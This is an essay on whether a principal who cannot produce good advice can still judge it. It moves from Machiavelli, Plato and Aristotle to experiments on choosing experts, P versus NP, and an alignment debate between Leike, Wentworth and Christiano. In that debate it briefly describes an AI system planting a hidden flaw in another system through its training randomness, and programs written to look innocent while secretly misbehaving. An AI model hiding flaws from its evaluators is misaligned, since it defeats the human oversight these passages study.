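# Whether a principal unable to produce good advice can still judge it

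## Machiavelli's claim and the steps of the argument

People take advice on matters they do not understand well enough to decide alone. A patient asks a surgeon whether to operate, and a finance minister asks economists about a tax. Each must then decide whether to follow the advice, but someone who lacks the knowledge to find the right course may also lack the knowledge to tell whether somebody else has found it. Niccolò Machiavelli (1469–1527), a Florentine official and diplomat, gave one of the best-known statements of this difficulty in *The Prince*, his short book on winning and keeping power, written around 1513. In W. K. Marriott's 1908 English translation, the rule is that "a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice".

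The *principal*, who in Machiavelli's case is the prince, receives advice, decides whether to follow it and bears the result. The *adviser* is the person or AI system that recommends a course of action to the principal. *Producing* advice means finding a good course of action oneself. *Judging* advice means telling good advice from bad once an adviser has offered it. The surgeon's patient cannot produce the advice, but may or may not be able to judge it. Machiavelli's word "wise" could refer to either ability.

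### Flatterers and the few chosen counsellors

The rule comes near the end of chapter 23, which is about flatterers. Machiavelli writes that courts are full of them, and that princes succumb because men take pleasure in their own affairs and deceive themselves about those affairs. The obvious defence is for a prince to let people know that the truth does not offend him, but once everyone may tell him the truth, they stop respecting him.

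Machiavelli therefore recommends a middle course. The prince should choose a few wise men and let only them speak frankly to him, and only on matters he raises. But he should ask them about everything, listen patiently, and show anger if he learns that one of them has held something back. Each counsellor should see that the more freely he speaks, the more he will please the prince. The prince should then decide alone and keep to his decision. A ruler who does otherwise is either brought down by flatterers or changes his mind with every new opinion and so loses his reputation.

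Machiavelli's example of a ruler who handled advice badly is the Holy Roman Emperor Maximilian I. According to Harvey Mansfield's notes to his 1985 translation of *The Prince*, Machiavelli heard the story from Luca Rinaldi, a bishop and ambassador of the emperor, whom he had met on an embassy in 1508. Maximilian consulted nobody and yet never got his own way. He kept his plans secret until he began to carry them out. The men around him then found out and objected, and he was pliant and gave in, so he undid one day what he had done the day before. Refusing advice had only delayed it until the worst possible time, when he had no means of resisting it.

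This procedure requires the prince to know which men are wise before he appoints them, and to decide alone after he has heard them. Frank speech gives him better material, but he still has to judge it.

### One adviser or many

Machiavelli then answers the objection that a prince with a reputation for prudence owes it to his good advisers. He says that people who think this are wrong, and that the rule about the unwise prince never fails.

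Machiavelli allows an exception to his claim. An unwise prince might by chance put himself entirely in the hands of one very prudent man. Such a prince may do well for a short time, but the man who governs for him will soon take his state. Machiavelli gives no example of this and hardly argues for it; presumably he thinks that a very able man with full control of a state needs no further help to keep it. He thus concedes that an unwise prince can receive good advice and benefit from it for a while. The prince is ruined because he cannot supervise the man who gives it.

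If the prince consults several people, their advice will conflict, and he will not know how to reconcile it. Each counsellor will think of his own interest, and the prince will not be able to recognize this or correct it. Hiring better men will not help, because men turn out bad unless some necessity makes them good. Machiavelli concludes that good advice, whoever gives it, comes from the prince's prudence, rather than his prudence from good advice.

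The prince chooses badly from the advice his counsellors offer, and they offer worse advice than they could because he can't tell when they do. Marriott's translation, "will never take good advice", emphasizes the first failure. Luigi Ricci's translation of *The Prince* has "cannot be well advised", which can cover both failures and is closer to the Italian, *non può essere consigliato bene*. Ricci's wording also fits Machiavelli's paragraph better, because much of it is about what counsellors do when nobody can check them.

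### "Not wise", "not experienced", "not inexperienced"

In a current web edition of Marriott's translation, the sentence about consulting several people begins oddly: "if a prince who is not inexperienced should take counsel from more than one". Taken literally, this means that even an experienced prince could not make use of a council.

The double negative is almost certainly a copying error, since the printed Everyman edition of Marriott's *The Prince* reads "not experienced". In *Il Principe*, Machiavelli wrote *uno principe che non sia savio*, a prince who is not wise, and Ricci and Mansfield both translate it that way. He had also used *savio* in the general rule a few lines earlier, so the two cases concern the same kind of prince. An unwise prince fails whether he relies entirely on one adviser or consults several.

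The web reading would also make the chapter contradict itself, because Machiavelli has just told the prudent prince to consult several wise men. Marriott's printed wording is a smaller departure, but it could also mislead, because a ruler outgrows inexperience and Machiavelli gives no hint that the unwise prince will improve.

### Three kinds of mind

One chapter earlier, in chapter 22 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli discusses how a prince chooses ministers and describes a ruler who cannot produce good advice but still manages very well. He distinguishes three kinds of mind. The first understands things by itself, the second understands what others have worked out, and the third does neither. He calls the first most excellent, the second good ("excellent" in the Italian), and the third useless.

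James Atkinson, in the notes to his edition of Machiavelli's *The Prince* (2008), traces the division to Livy, and before him to Hesiod, and observes that it was nearly a proverb among the ancients. In Hesiod and Livy, the man in the middle rank *obeys* good advice, but Machiavelli has him *discern* (*discerne*) what others understand. Discerning is harder than obeying but safer, because a man who merely obeys can just as easily follow foolish advice.

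Machiavelli's example is Pandolfo Petrucci, the ruler of Siena, whose minister was Antonio Giordani da Venafro, a professor of law. Machiavelli thought highly of Venafro, and Atkinson quotes a 1505 dispatch in which he described him as Petrucci's "very heart". Machiavelli writes that everyone who knew Venafro judged Petrucci an able man for employing him. He concludes that Petrucci had at least the discerning sort of mind, if not the self-sufficient sort. A ruler with a discerning mind may have no inventiveness, but he can tell the good from the bad in what his minister says and does. He praises the good and corrects the bad, so "the servant cannot hope to deceive him, and is kept honest".

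This is a weak inference about Petrucci, because a ruler might get a good minister by luck, as chapter 23 allows. Machiavelli's better evidence would be that Petrucci kept Venafro and kept him loyal, since a lucky appointment would not by itself keep a minister loyal.

The passage is much stronger as an account of what a ruler needs. The Italian contrasts *iudicio*, judgement, with *invenzione*, which comes from the Latin for finding. Marriott translates *invenzione* as "initiative", which suggests that a ruler without it lacks energy, while Ricci's translation of chapter 22 of *The Prince* has "originality of intellect". Cicero had divided the study of argument into the same two parts, finding arguments and judging them. Whether or not Machiavelli had that division in mind, he relies on it when he plainly admits that a ruler can judge advice without being able to produce it.

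The last clause about Petrucci also explains chapter 23's brief claim that men are good only under necessity. A master who can spot bad work creates that necessity. His judgement is therefore useful both when he sorts the advice he receives and earlier, when the minister decides what to say.

### The strong and the weak reading

The rule in chapter 23 can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, a principal gets good advice only if he could have produced it himself, so advice does little more than save him time. On the weak reading, he only needs to be able to judge the advice, so he may benefit from advisers who know far more than he does.

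Some of the wording supports the strong reading. Machiavelli says a prince cannot be advised if he is not wise *per sé stesso*, by himself, which recalls the best kind of mind, one that understands *da sé*, by itself. But the preceding sentence is about princes who seem prudent only because of their advisers, so "by himself" most naturally means that the prince's wisdom must be his own and not borrowed. That wisdom could be an ability to judge ideas as well as an ability to invent them.

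The rest of the evidence supports the weak reading. In chapter 22, Machiavelli says that we may always call a prince wise (*savio*) when his ministers are capable and faithful, because he has known how to recognise them as capable and keep them faithful. The disputed rule uses the same word, and here the prince earns it by judging. The unwise prince of chapter 23 can neither correct his counsellors nor understand them (*correggere*, *conoscere*), and the same two verbs describe what the discerning prince of chapter 22 does with his minister. The prince whom nobody can advise closely resembles the man with the useless kind of mind. In chapter 21, Machiavelli defines prudence as knowing how to recognise the qualities of different inconveniences and take the least bad as good. This definition requires the prudent man to judge the options, but not to have thought of them himself.

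Atkinson finds the two chapters inconsistent and attributes this to the distinction between kinds of mind. He also remarks that chapter 23's advice seems meant for a prince who discerns what others understand, and that Machiavelli may have thought the self-sufficient mind an impossible perfection. If so, reading "wise" as "able to judge" removes most of the inconsistency.

The weak reading also has a problem, because "a principal who cannot tell good advice from bad will not be well advised" sounds almost tautological. The claim does have some content, since a principal with no judgement could still do well if his advisers were reliably honest and competent, and Machiavelli denies that they will be. But it leaves open what the ability to judge consists of and how an ignorant principal could acquire it.

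### The argument in numbered steps

The strong reading deserves a full statement all the same, because many people who have never opened Machiavelli find it plausible. With the unspoken steps filled in, the argument for it is this:

1. Advisers follow their own interests unless something compels them to serve the principal.
2. If the principal leaves everything to one adviser, he gets good government only by luck, and the adviser soon takes his place.
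3. If he consults several advisers, they give him conflicting advice and he has to choose.
4. A principal who could not have produced the best proposal cannot recognise it by examining the proposals. *Those who reply that answers are often easier to check than to find reject this premise.*
5. He cannot recognise it from what he knows about the advisers either. *Those who would judge advisers by their past results reject this premise.*
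6. Nor can he bring it to light by questioning the advisers against each other. *Those who put their faith in rival advisers reject this premise.*
7. Therefore a principal who could not have produced good advice will not be well advised, except by luck and for a short time.

Machiavelli asserts the first three steps more or less outright. Steps 4 to 6 expand on his brief remark that the unwise prince can neither unite his counsellors' opinions nor see through the men who hold them. The conclusion depends on each of steps 4 to 6, so a critic needs to refute only one, though a reply that works for one sort of question may fail for another.

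Machiavelli himself contradicts step 4, since Petrucci recognises good work that he could not have invented. A defender of the strong reading has to say that Petrucci was mistaken about his own abilities, or that he secretly had some of Venafro's ability.

The argument also does not explain why an unwise prince could not secure his minister's loyalty with rewards. In chapter 22 Machiavelli advises the prince to honour his minister, enrich him and give him many responsibilities, so that he wants nothing more and fears a change of ruler. A prince without much discernment could do this, and it would weaken step 1 by tying the adviser's fortunes to the principal's. Machiavelli might answer that such a prince would enrich the wrong man. Even if the rewards worked, a loyal minister could still be mistaken.

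On the weak reading, Machiavelli has already granted that a principal can judge advice without being able to produce it, so the three replies no longer refute him. They are instead proposals about where a principal's judgement might come from when he lacks the adviser's knowledge.

### Four tasks of judging

"Judging advice" covers at least four tasks, and one of Machiavelli's own cases shows how they differ. In chapter 21 he recalls that the Venetians joined France in attacking the Duke of Milan, an alliance that they could have avoided and that ruined them. Suppose an adviser had proposed the plan to a Venetian senator beforehand.

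The senator might try to *recognise one good proposal*, which means judging whether the alliance, taken alone, is good enough to adopt. For that he needs a standard and some idea of the consequences. *Ranking several* proposals, such as the alliance, neutrality and an agreement with Milan, requires less, because he only has to see which are better than others. But he could rank all three correctly and still not know whether any of them is good. Machiavelli's definition of prudence in terms of the least bad option describes ranking. He thought rulers were usually in this situation, since no state can count on finding a perfectly safe course.

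*Finding an error* is a separate task. The senator may notice that if the attack succeeds, Venice will be at the mercy of a stronger partner, which is Machiavelli's own reason against such alliances. That observation alone could defeat the proposal, even if the senator has no better plan and could never have devised this one. Finding no error is less conclusive, because it supports the plan only to the extent that the senator is able to find errors.

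Finally, he may set the plan aside and *choose whom to trust*. If he learns that the French are paying his adviser, he has reason to be suspicious even if he understands nothing about war. Machiavelli's "test which never fails" is of this kind. It tells a prince not to trust a minister he sees thinking more of his own interests than of the prince's. The test is less reliable than Machiavelli claims, because an honest but foolish minister would pass it. A principal who cannot tell whose interests a policy serves will also have trouble applying it to a minister who is careful about appearances.

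So the question of whether a given principal can judge advice may have four answers. The rulers in the two chapters of *The Prince* face different tasks. Petrucci watches one minister for years, sees what he does as well as what he says, and corrects his mistakes. The unwise prince of chapter 23 has to rank conflicting advice from several counsellors before anyone has acted on it. A ruler might well be able to do the first task but not the second.

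## Whether judging takes the same knowledge as producing

If the strong reading of Machiavelli is right, the Venetian senator can judge a plan for an alliance with France only if he could have drawn it up himself. Plato argued for something close to this about nineteen centuries earlier.

### How to tell a doctor from a pretender

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates and the Athenian aristocrat Critias try to define temperance. Critias proposes that it is a "science of science", the ability to know what one does and does not know and to recognize the same in other people. Socrates grants that this would be very useful, because people who had it would attempt only what they understood and leave everything else to those who knew, so a household or city run this way would make no mistakes. Someone with this ability would in effect be a perfect recipient of advice, who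 could always find the right doctor without knowing any medicine.

Socrates then argues that the science of science could not make anyone such a person. We know what is healthy through medicine, and what is in tune through music. Someone with only the science of science might see that another man has some kind of knowledge, but not what it is about. What makes a science medicine is its subject, health and disease, so to test a doctor as a doctor, the examiner must ask whether what the man says about cases of health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right. Answering either question takes medical knowledge, so the examiner would have to be a doctor himself. If he isn't, he can't tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one or wrongly thinks he is. Only a craftsman can recognise others in his own craft. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) traces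 the modern problem of which expert a layperson should believe back to this passage.

Socrates concedes that someone who has the science of science and has also learnt a particular subject will test other people's knowledge of that subject more surely. On this account, a general shrewdness about evidence helps someone judge medicine only if they already know some medicine.

Even if every step of Socrates' argument is correct, it does not quite establish the strong reading. It requires the judge to have the doctor's art, but not to be capable of finding this treatment for this patient. A family doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may see at once, when a colleague names it, that it explains all the symptoms, and so judge a diagnosis she could not have produced. The argument, if it works, therefore shows only which field a judge must know, and a ruler like Petrucci, who knew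 politics but had no inventiveness, could readily accept it.

The most doubtful step in Socrates' argument is the claim that only someone who knows medicine can check a doctor's words and acts. He imagines an examiner who questions the doctor and watches him work, but he leaves out whether the patient eventually recovers, which people who don't know medicine can often see.

### The householder, the pilot and the diner

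Aristotle takes up the same problem in the *Politics* (translated by William Ellis as *A Treatise on Government*) while defending the right of ordinary citizens to elect officials and hold them to account. He considers the objection that only a doctor can say whether a doctor has treated someone correctly, so only people who know how to govern should judge those who govern.

Part of Aristotle's reply is that "doctor" can mean someone who has studied medicine without practising it, and that we let such people judge as readily as practitioners. This loosens Plato's premise but doesn't refute it, since the educated amateur does know some medicine. Aristotle also thinks that people who judge poorly one by one may judge well together, as a supper to which many contribute can be better than one that a single person pays for. This second argument doesn't help a principal who has to decide alone.

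His more radical reply is that in some arts the maker is not the only or the best judge of the work. The person who lives in a house judges it better than its builder does, a pilot judges a rudder better than a carpenter does, and a diner judges a meal better than the cook does.

Aristotle rejects the premise, which Plato gives to Socrates, that judging a craftsman's work requires judging his knowledge. A householder judges his house without judging what the builder knows. He can notice that the kitchen fills with smoke without knowing how to build a chimney. He also knows how his family lives, which the builder does not.

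Aristotle's examples are convenient, though, because people can judge much of the quality of a house, rudder or meal by using it. Even so, a householder is a poor judge of whether the foundations will last forty years, and a diner can't taste a slow poison. A patient is often less able to judge than either. He knows that his fever has gone, but most fevers go away by themselves, and to tell whether the medicine cured him, he would need some of the knowledge that Socrates said he lacked.

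Aristotle's model also fits advice badly because the principal usually has to judge advice before he can use it. The senator cannot try out the French alliance for a year before deciding whether to support it. But a user's knowledge can help even beforehand. When the householder is shown a builder's drawing, he can see that the only way to the bedroom is through the kitchen, and reject the design.

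Most advice contains both a prediction of what will happen if the principal follows it and a valuation of that outcome as better for the principal than the alternatives. Suppose a surgeon recommends a knee operation that will give the patient, after three months on crutches, a four in five chance of walking without pain. The patient cannot check those odds, but she can already judge better than the surgeon whether they are worth three months on crutches. Plato's argument applies to the prediction and Aristotle's to the valuation. A ruler who has clear aims but knows nothing of causes can reject advice whose predicted outcome he does not want. If he does want the outcome, he cannot tell whether the advice will produce it.

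### Poor performers as judges of other people's work

In *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning defended a premise similar to Plato's, that the skills a person needs to perform well are much the same as those needed to recognise a good performance. In four studies, students took tests of humour, grammar or logic and then estimated how well they had done, including how they ranked against other students. Those in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning called this a dual burden, because people who lack a skill make mistakes and, for the same reason, fail to recognise them. In the last study, a short lesson in logic made the weakest students' estimates of their own performance more accurate.

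How people rank themselves is only indirect evidence of how they would judge advice, because advice comes from someone else. A follow-up to the grammar study gives more direct evidence. A few weeks after the test, Kruger and Dunning invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top, and had each grade five tests that other students had taken. The strong students' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students. Seeing the other tests also led the strong students to raise their estimates of their own rank, which had been too low, while the weak students continued to overrate themselves.

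Critics have mostly attacked the self-rankings. The mathematician Eric Gaze pointed out in Fortune (2023) that students in the bottom quarter are, on average, at percentile 12.5, so nearly any mistake they make about their rank will be an overestimate. In the logic study, the bottom quarter put themselves at the 62nd percentile and the top quarter at the 68th. Students made much the same guess, somewhat above average, whatever their score. Gaze and his colleagues then assigned random scores and random self-rankings to more than a thousand invented people. Self-rankings averaged about 50 in every quarter, so the bottom quarter overrated themselves by 37.5 points. The bottom quarter of real students overrated themselves by 49.5 points, and the extra 12 are what one would expect if everyone thinks they are a bit better than average.

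The blog Oikofuge replies that in the original results, weak students overrated themselves much more than strong students underrated themselves, and that this asymmetry is too large for such effects to explain. But a general tendency for people to think they are above average would also produce it.

Later studies give the original explanation mixed support. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, compared 929 people's intelligence scores with their ratings of their own intelligence. Low scorers' ratings followed their scores about as closely as anyone else's did. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers*, repeated the grammar and logic studies with large online samples. They concluded that weak performers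 were also worse at telling which of their answers were right. The original explanation is probably partly right, but the gap between the 12th and the 62nd percentile is a bad measure of how much.

The statistical objection does not apply to the grading of other people's tests, which did not depend on the graders' opinion of their own rank. This result matters most for Machiavelli's question, although it comes from only 36 students. It still gives the strong reading little support, because a correlation of 0.37 means that even students near the bottom of the class could, to some extent, tell better work from worse.

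Kruger and Dunning's tests also required little production. In the humour study, students rated how funny jokes were, without having to write any, and scored well by agreeing with professional comedians. In the grammar test, students judged whether part of a sentence was correct or which of several rewordings should replace it. Someone who is bad at picking the correct sentence will also be bad at marking other people's choices, because the two tasks are nearly the same. Testing the strong reading would require finding people who cannot write a good joke and seeing whether they laugh at one.

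### Good performers and helpful advice

A principal might try to avoid judging advice by taking it from whoever performs best. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested this shortcut in *Tips from the top* (2022). As Emma Young (2022) describes the first study, more than 1,000 people played Word Scramble, with 60 seconds to find as many words as possible in a four-by-four grid of letters. They tended to expect the best players to give the best advice.

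The researchers then gave new players advice that earlier players had written, without telling them how well the writers had played. Tips from the best players helped no more than tips from the others, but the American radio company Audacy reported that they sounded better to the people who received them. The best players had written more tips, and *Experts don’t always give better advice*, in The Brighter Side of News, quotes the researchers' conclusion that people "seem to mistake quantity for quality".

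Levari and his colleagues suggested several reasons why skilled players were not more helpful. Someone who does a thing by habit may forget to mention the basics. According to ScienceBlog, they also suggested that an excellent performer may be bad at explaining what he knows, and that a long list of tips may be more than anyone can put into practice.

These results also weaken Aristotle's case for the user as judge. The players had tried out the advice and still misjudged how much it had helped. Each knew his own scores but not what he would have scored with somebody else's tips, just as a patient whose fever has gone doesn't know whether it would have gone without the treatment. But a word game is very different from statecraft, and in fields where beginners' advice is dangerous, the best performers may well deserve their reputation.

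### Picking the expert from the answers alone

Principals often have their own opinions on a question, and they tend to trust an adviser who shares them. In *‘Identify the Expert’*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment in which this habit cost participants money. They had 600 people in England and Wales answer ten economics questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them the recommendations of two computerised advisers. One adviser always gave the answer on which academic economists agreed. The other gave the answer that was more popular in a pilot survey, which was correct on only four questions. Participants knew how both advisers worked, but not which was which. They earned £3.15 if they chose the accurate one and £1.05 if they chose the other.

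Only 32.5% of the first group of 200 chose the expert. They would have done better by tossing a coin.

A second group also learned how many questions they had answered correctly themselves. If a participant got six right, she must agree with the expert on exactly six questions, because the expert is always right. She can therefore identify the expert by counting agreements, unless both advisers agree with her equally often. Only 42% of this group chose the expert. A third group did the same task with a stranger's answers and score, so that their pride was not at stake, and 34% chose the expert.

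This is a very strong reply to Plato, since a person who knew no economics could have used arithmetic to identify the economist with certainty. But it is discouraging evidence about how people choose advisers. Excluding ties, about 85% of the first group chose the adviser who agreed with them more often. Most people in the other groups did too, although those groups had the means to do better.

Some knowledge of economics seems to help. *The Expert and the Charlatan*, by Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment in which 272 students chose between an expert and an inaccurate adviser. It used eleven questions, most with four options, and the expert usually had an 85% chance of being right. Among students who did not know how the inaccurate adviser picked his answers, 15% chose the expert, compared with 28% of those who knew that he always gave the popular answer.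 A student in the second group could have reasoned that a layperson with average knowledge would agree with the popular answer about 63% of the time and with the expert only about 43% of the time, so he should have suspected the adviser he agreed with more. Students who chose the expert had answered an average of 5.4 questions correctly on their own, and the rest 4.7, though both groups believed they had got about six. Even after the experimenters had revealed the correct answers one at a time, only about half of all the students sided with the expert.

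Practice in a field does not always make people good at judging advice in it. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked 102 tournament chess players in Lebanon to choose from four answers about which side stood better in a position and by how much. The players could then revise their answers after seeing those of either an international master, who was right on 75% of the positions, or a casual player, who was right on 15%. The researchers found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad when they knew only that it was equally likely to come from either adviser.

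Across all conditions, the master's advice raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points in both groups, from 41.2% to 50.8% for the stronger players and from 32.9% to 42.5% for the weaker ones. If players had followed the advice whenever it was likely to be better than their own answer, the stronger ones would have gained 22 points and the weaker ones 30, so the weaker players lost more by ignoring the master.

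In all these experiments the advisers gave answers without reasons, whereas Petrucci could ask Venafro for his. A chess master who says only that Black is slightly better gives a weak player nothing to examine, but if he adds that the white knight has no safe square, she can check that on the board. The experiments are therefore better evidence about ranking conflicting answers than about judging an argument.

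### Whether an answer would change the decision

*Revealed preferences over experts and quacks and failures of contingent reasoning* (Yan Xu, 2022) studies a mistake that does not come from ignorance of the subject. Its example is a medical test, but the same reasoning applies to a human adviser. Suppose that 60 out of 100 patients have a tumour. A doctor who always bets on a tumour is right 60 times. A test gives the correct diagnosis for 42 of the 60 patients who have a tumour and 18 of the 40 who do not, so a doctor who follows it is also right 42 + 18 = 60 times. Xu calls such a test a quack because neither result gives the doctor a reason to change her bet, since even after a negative result the chance of a tumour is still one half.

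A different test is correct for 65% of the patients with a tumour and 55% of those without. It misses more tumours, but a doctor who follows it is right 61 times (39 + 22). Xu calls this test an expert because one of its results would justify a different decision.

Xu had 58 students make 14 choices each from sets of such tests, which she presented as boxes of coloured balls. They chose a quack 35% of the time, compared with the 41% expected from choosing at random. Once they had picked a test, their estimates of what each result implied were mostly close to correct, and they nearly always bet accordingly. But they chose the test by rules of thumb, such as making the colours in the two boxes as different as possible, without first asking whether any result would change their bet. Students who did better on a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers chose fewer quacks.

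A flatterer is a quack in Xu's sense. If he always tells the prince what the prince already thinks, he may be right most of the time, but the prince gains nothing by consulting him. The prince can see this without knowing anything about war or taxes.

### What the judge can leave to the adviser

A principal can leave it to the adviser to come up with an answer, as the family doctor does when her colleague names the rare disease. He can also leave others to carry it out, just as a pilot does not need to be able to carve a rudder. Plato's examiner seems to need to know all of medicine only because Socrates asks him to certify the doctor's knowledge in general. A principal deciding on one proposal needs to know the matters it depends on, and he may need to know only one of them to find an error, as with the senator's objection to the French alliance.

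The principal must decide for himself what his aims are and what he would do if the advice were different. He also needs a fair idea of how much he doesn't know, or he will take agreement with himself as a sign of expertise. To check the adviser's predictions, he must also either know enough about the subject to test some of the reasons behind them or have some other fact that lets him judge them. The participants who learned their own scores in the economics experiment had such a fact, but only because the experimenters already knew the answers.

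## When an answer is easier to check than to find

The first reply to Machiavelli rejects step 4, that a principal cannot recognise a good proposal he could not have produced. Suppose a woman wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. If she tries the primes in order, she reaches the answer at the 23rd prime, 83. If an adviser tells her that the numbers are 83 and 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication, even if he is dishonest or knows no mathematics.

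Adding two digits to the number makes the longest search by this method take nearly ten times as long, but adds only a little work to the multiplication. At a few hundred digits, a patient schoolchild could still do the multiplication, though no computer could finish the search.

Computer scientists use the name *NP* for the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Factoring 8051 fits this definition when the question is whether 8051 has a factor between 2 and 89, and the number 83 proves that it does. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, *NP-Completeness and the Sweep of Complexity Theory*, give the standard example, which is whether the true-or-false variables in a logical formula can be set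 so that the whole formula is true. A proposed setting is easy to check, but with 30 variables a search may have to go through more than a billion settings.

The definition doesn't guarantee that the answer "no" is easy to check. If an adviser says that no setting makes the formula true, the principal has no setting to test, and no known kind of short proof works for every such formula. Much advice has this form. An adviser who says that no better offer will come, or that his plan has no serious flaw, is making a claim about all the possibilities he has not shown the principal.

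### What P ≠ NP would mean for advice

*P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without any help. Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the proof and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that for some questions in NP no quick method gives the right answer every time, but nobody has proved it. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that a proof would have to rule out every possible method, including methods that do no searching and make no obvious sense. Factoring 8051 illustrates the difficulty on a small scale. The number is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), so a person who notices that it is 49 less than 8100 can factor it without trying the 23 primes up to 83.

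If P ≠ NP, step 4 is false as a general rule, because for some problems answers would be quick to check but no quick method could always find them. This would reveal little about any particular piece of advice, because P ≠ NP concerns the hardest cases of a problem as they get longer, and the principal's own case might be easy. Scott Aaronson points out in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* that it would remain a separate question whether such problems are easy on average. P ≠ NP also concerns only questions whose answers are already known to have a quick check, so it would not help a Venetian senator determine whether "Should we join France?" is one of them.

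The first reply does not depend on P ≠ NP either. It requires only that Machiavelli's prince, with his limited time and talent, be able to check something he could not find himself. Even if somebody proved that P = NP, most people would still find it easier to multiply 83 by 97 than to factor 8051.

### Leike's examples from ordinary life

Many people believe that the same holds far beyond mathematics. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) argues that "evaluation is easier than generation" in most areas of life. People who could never play professional football can see who is winning, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and companies judge their employees in a fraction of the time the work takes. Leike based a research plan at OpenAI partly on this claim. He wanted AI systems to do much of the work of alignment research, which tries to make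 AI systems do what people intend, while humans checked the results.

Leike's most precise example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, which is roughly the conference's acceptance rate, would agree about 62% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

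A bigger problem for Machiavelli's question is that the reviewers write such papers themselves. Their 12 hours show that judging is faster than doing the work for people who could do both, which even the strong reading allows. The football spectators are better evidence because they can't play, but they judge mostly by the scoreboard. Leike also mentions chess, where he grants that positions can be hard to evaluate. The Lebanese tournament players in the previous section judged fewer than half of the positions correctly on their own.

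Leike lists several exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to find out what the pills contain, and the market is full of bad supplements. He also warns that work by someone who wants to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For instance, an AI system could plant a hidden flaw in another system just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and an evaluator who had never heard of this trick would miss the flaw. If the evaluator is afraid even to run a suspicious program, Leike thinks writing a new one might be easier than finding what is wrong with the old one.

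### Wentworth and Christiano on programs that halt

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputed the general principle in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argued that people get the idea from P ≠ NP, but that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. They can therefore conclude only that checking is easier than finding among problems that are easy to check, which he called "rather a less impressive claim".

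He then offered a problem whose answer is easier to find than to check. A program *halts* if it eventually stops. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a single word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, answered in the comments that the idea comes from everyday experience, not complexity theory. People review papers with less effort than it takes to write them, and they often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases are hard. Someone who has to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very fine instruments, but the person checking can also ask for a taller pile.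 Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic can ask for another.

Wentworth replied that the real difficulty was that there might be an adversary. A checker has to handle whatever anyone submits, and someone who wants a bad answer accepted will look for cases that fool the checker. The principal will be confident about those cases, so he won't think to send them back. Wentworth added that reviewing seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if missing one carried the death penalty.

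Christiano answered that nobody would then be competent to write one either. Delegating work requires only a reasonable chance of catching fraud. He agreed that security flaws in software are hard to find, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while the defender has to search everywhere. But once someone points out a real flaw, others can usually confirm it easily, so the principal can get help with the search, including from AI systems. He asked Wentworth for an example of a flaw that is very hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

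Wentworth said he would not expect to notice such flaws even if they were common, so the lack of examples proved little. He cited the notorious unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that an ordinary juror may be unable to see a mistake in one lawyer's case even after the other lawyer exposes it. Another commenter objected that juries might go wrong because courts explain the rules badly or because jurors ignore them.

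Christiano's last point was that a flaw could count as an example even if it was visible. He suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only experts can confirm. With software, someone who doubts that a flaw is real can let the person claiming it carry out the attack. He had looked at some results of a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

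Christiano has the better argument about single flaws. The senator who overlooked the danger of a stronger partner would probably see it at once if somebody mentioned it. But as another commenter wrote, confirming one flaw is very different from confirming that there are none. A principal can correct every mistake that others point out and still not know whether any remain. He needs to know that none do, or something close to that, before he stakes a city on the plan.

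Sending back unclear answers also has a drawback that Christiano does not discuss. An adviser who knows far more than the principal may be unable to make his best advice clear to him. A principal who insists on clarity will then get only advice that is not much better than what he could have thought of himself, which is close to what the strong reading predicts.

### Asking for the proof as well

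Some commenters thought the halting example was unfair because the programmer hands over a program with no proof that it halts, whereas in NP the checker always gets a proof along with the answer. One argued more precisely that P and NP are classes of questions and leave open what form the proofs take, while Wentworth fixes one arrangement, in which the checker receives only the program. If we may choose any system of proofs that covers all the true answers and none of the false ones, checking is never harder than finding. If some procedure finds the proofs, we can let the "proof" be a blank sheet of paper and have the checker run the procedure herself, so that checking takes the same work as finding.

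A variation on the factoring puzzle shows why the form of the proof matters. An adviser multiplies 83 by 97 and tells the principal only that the result, 8051, is the product of exactly two primes. He has done one multiplication, but she has to factor the number to check his claim. If he also gives her 83 and 97, she only has to multiply them and check that both are prime.

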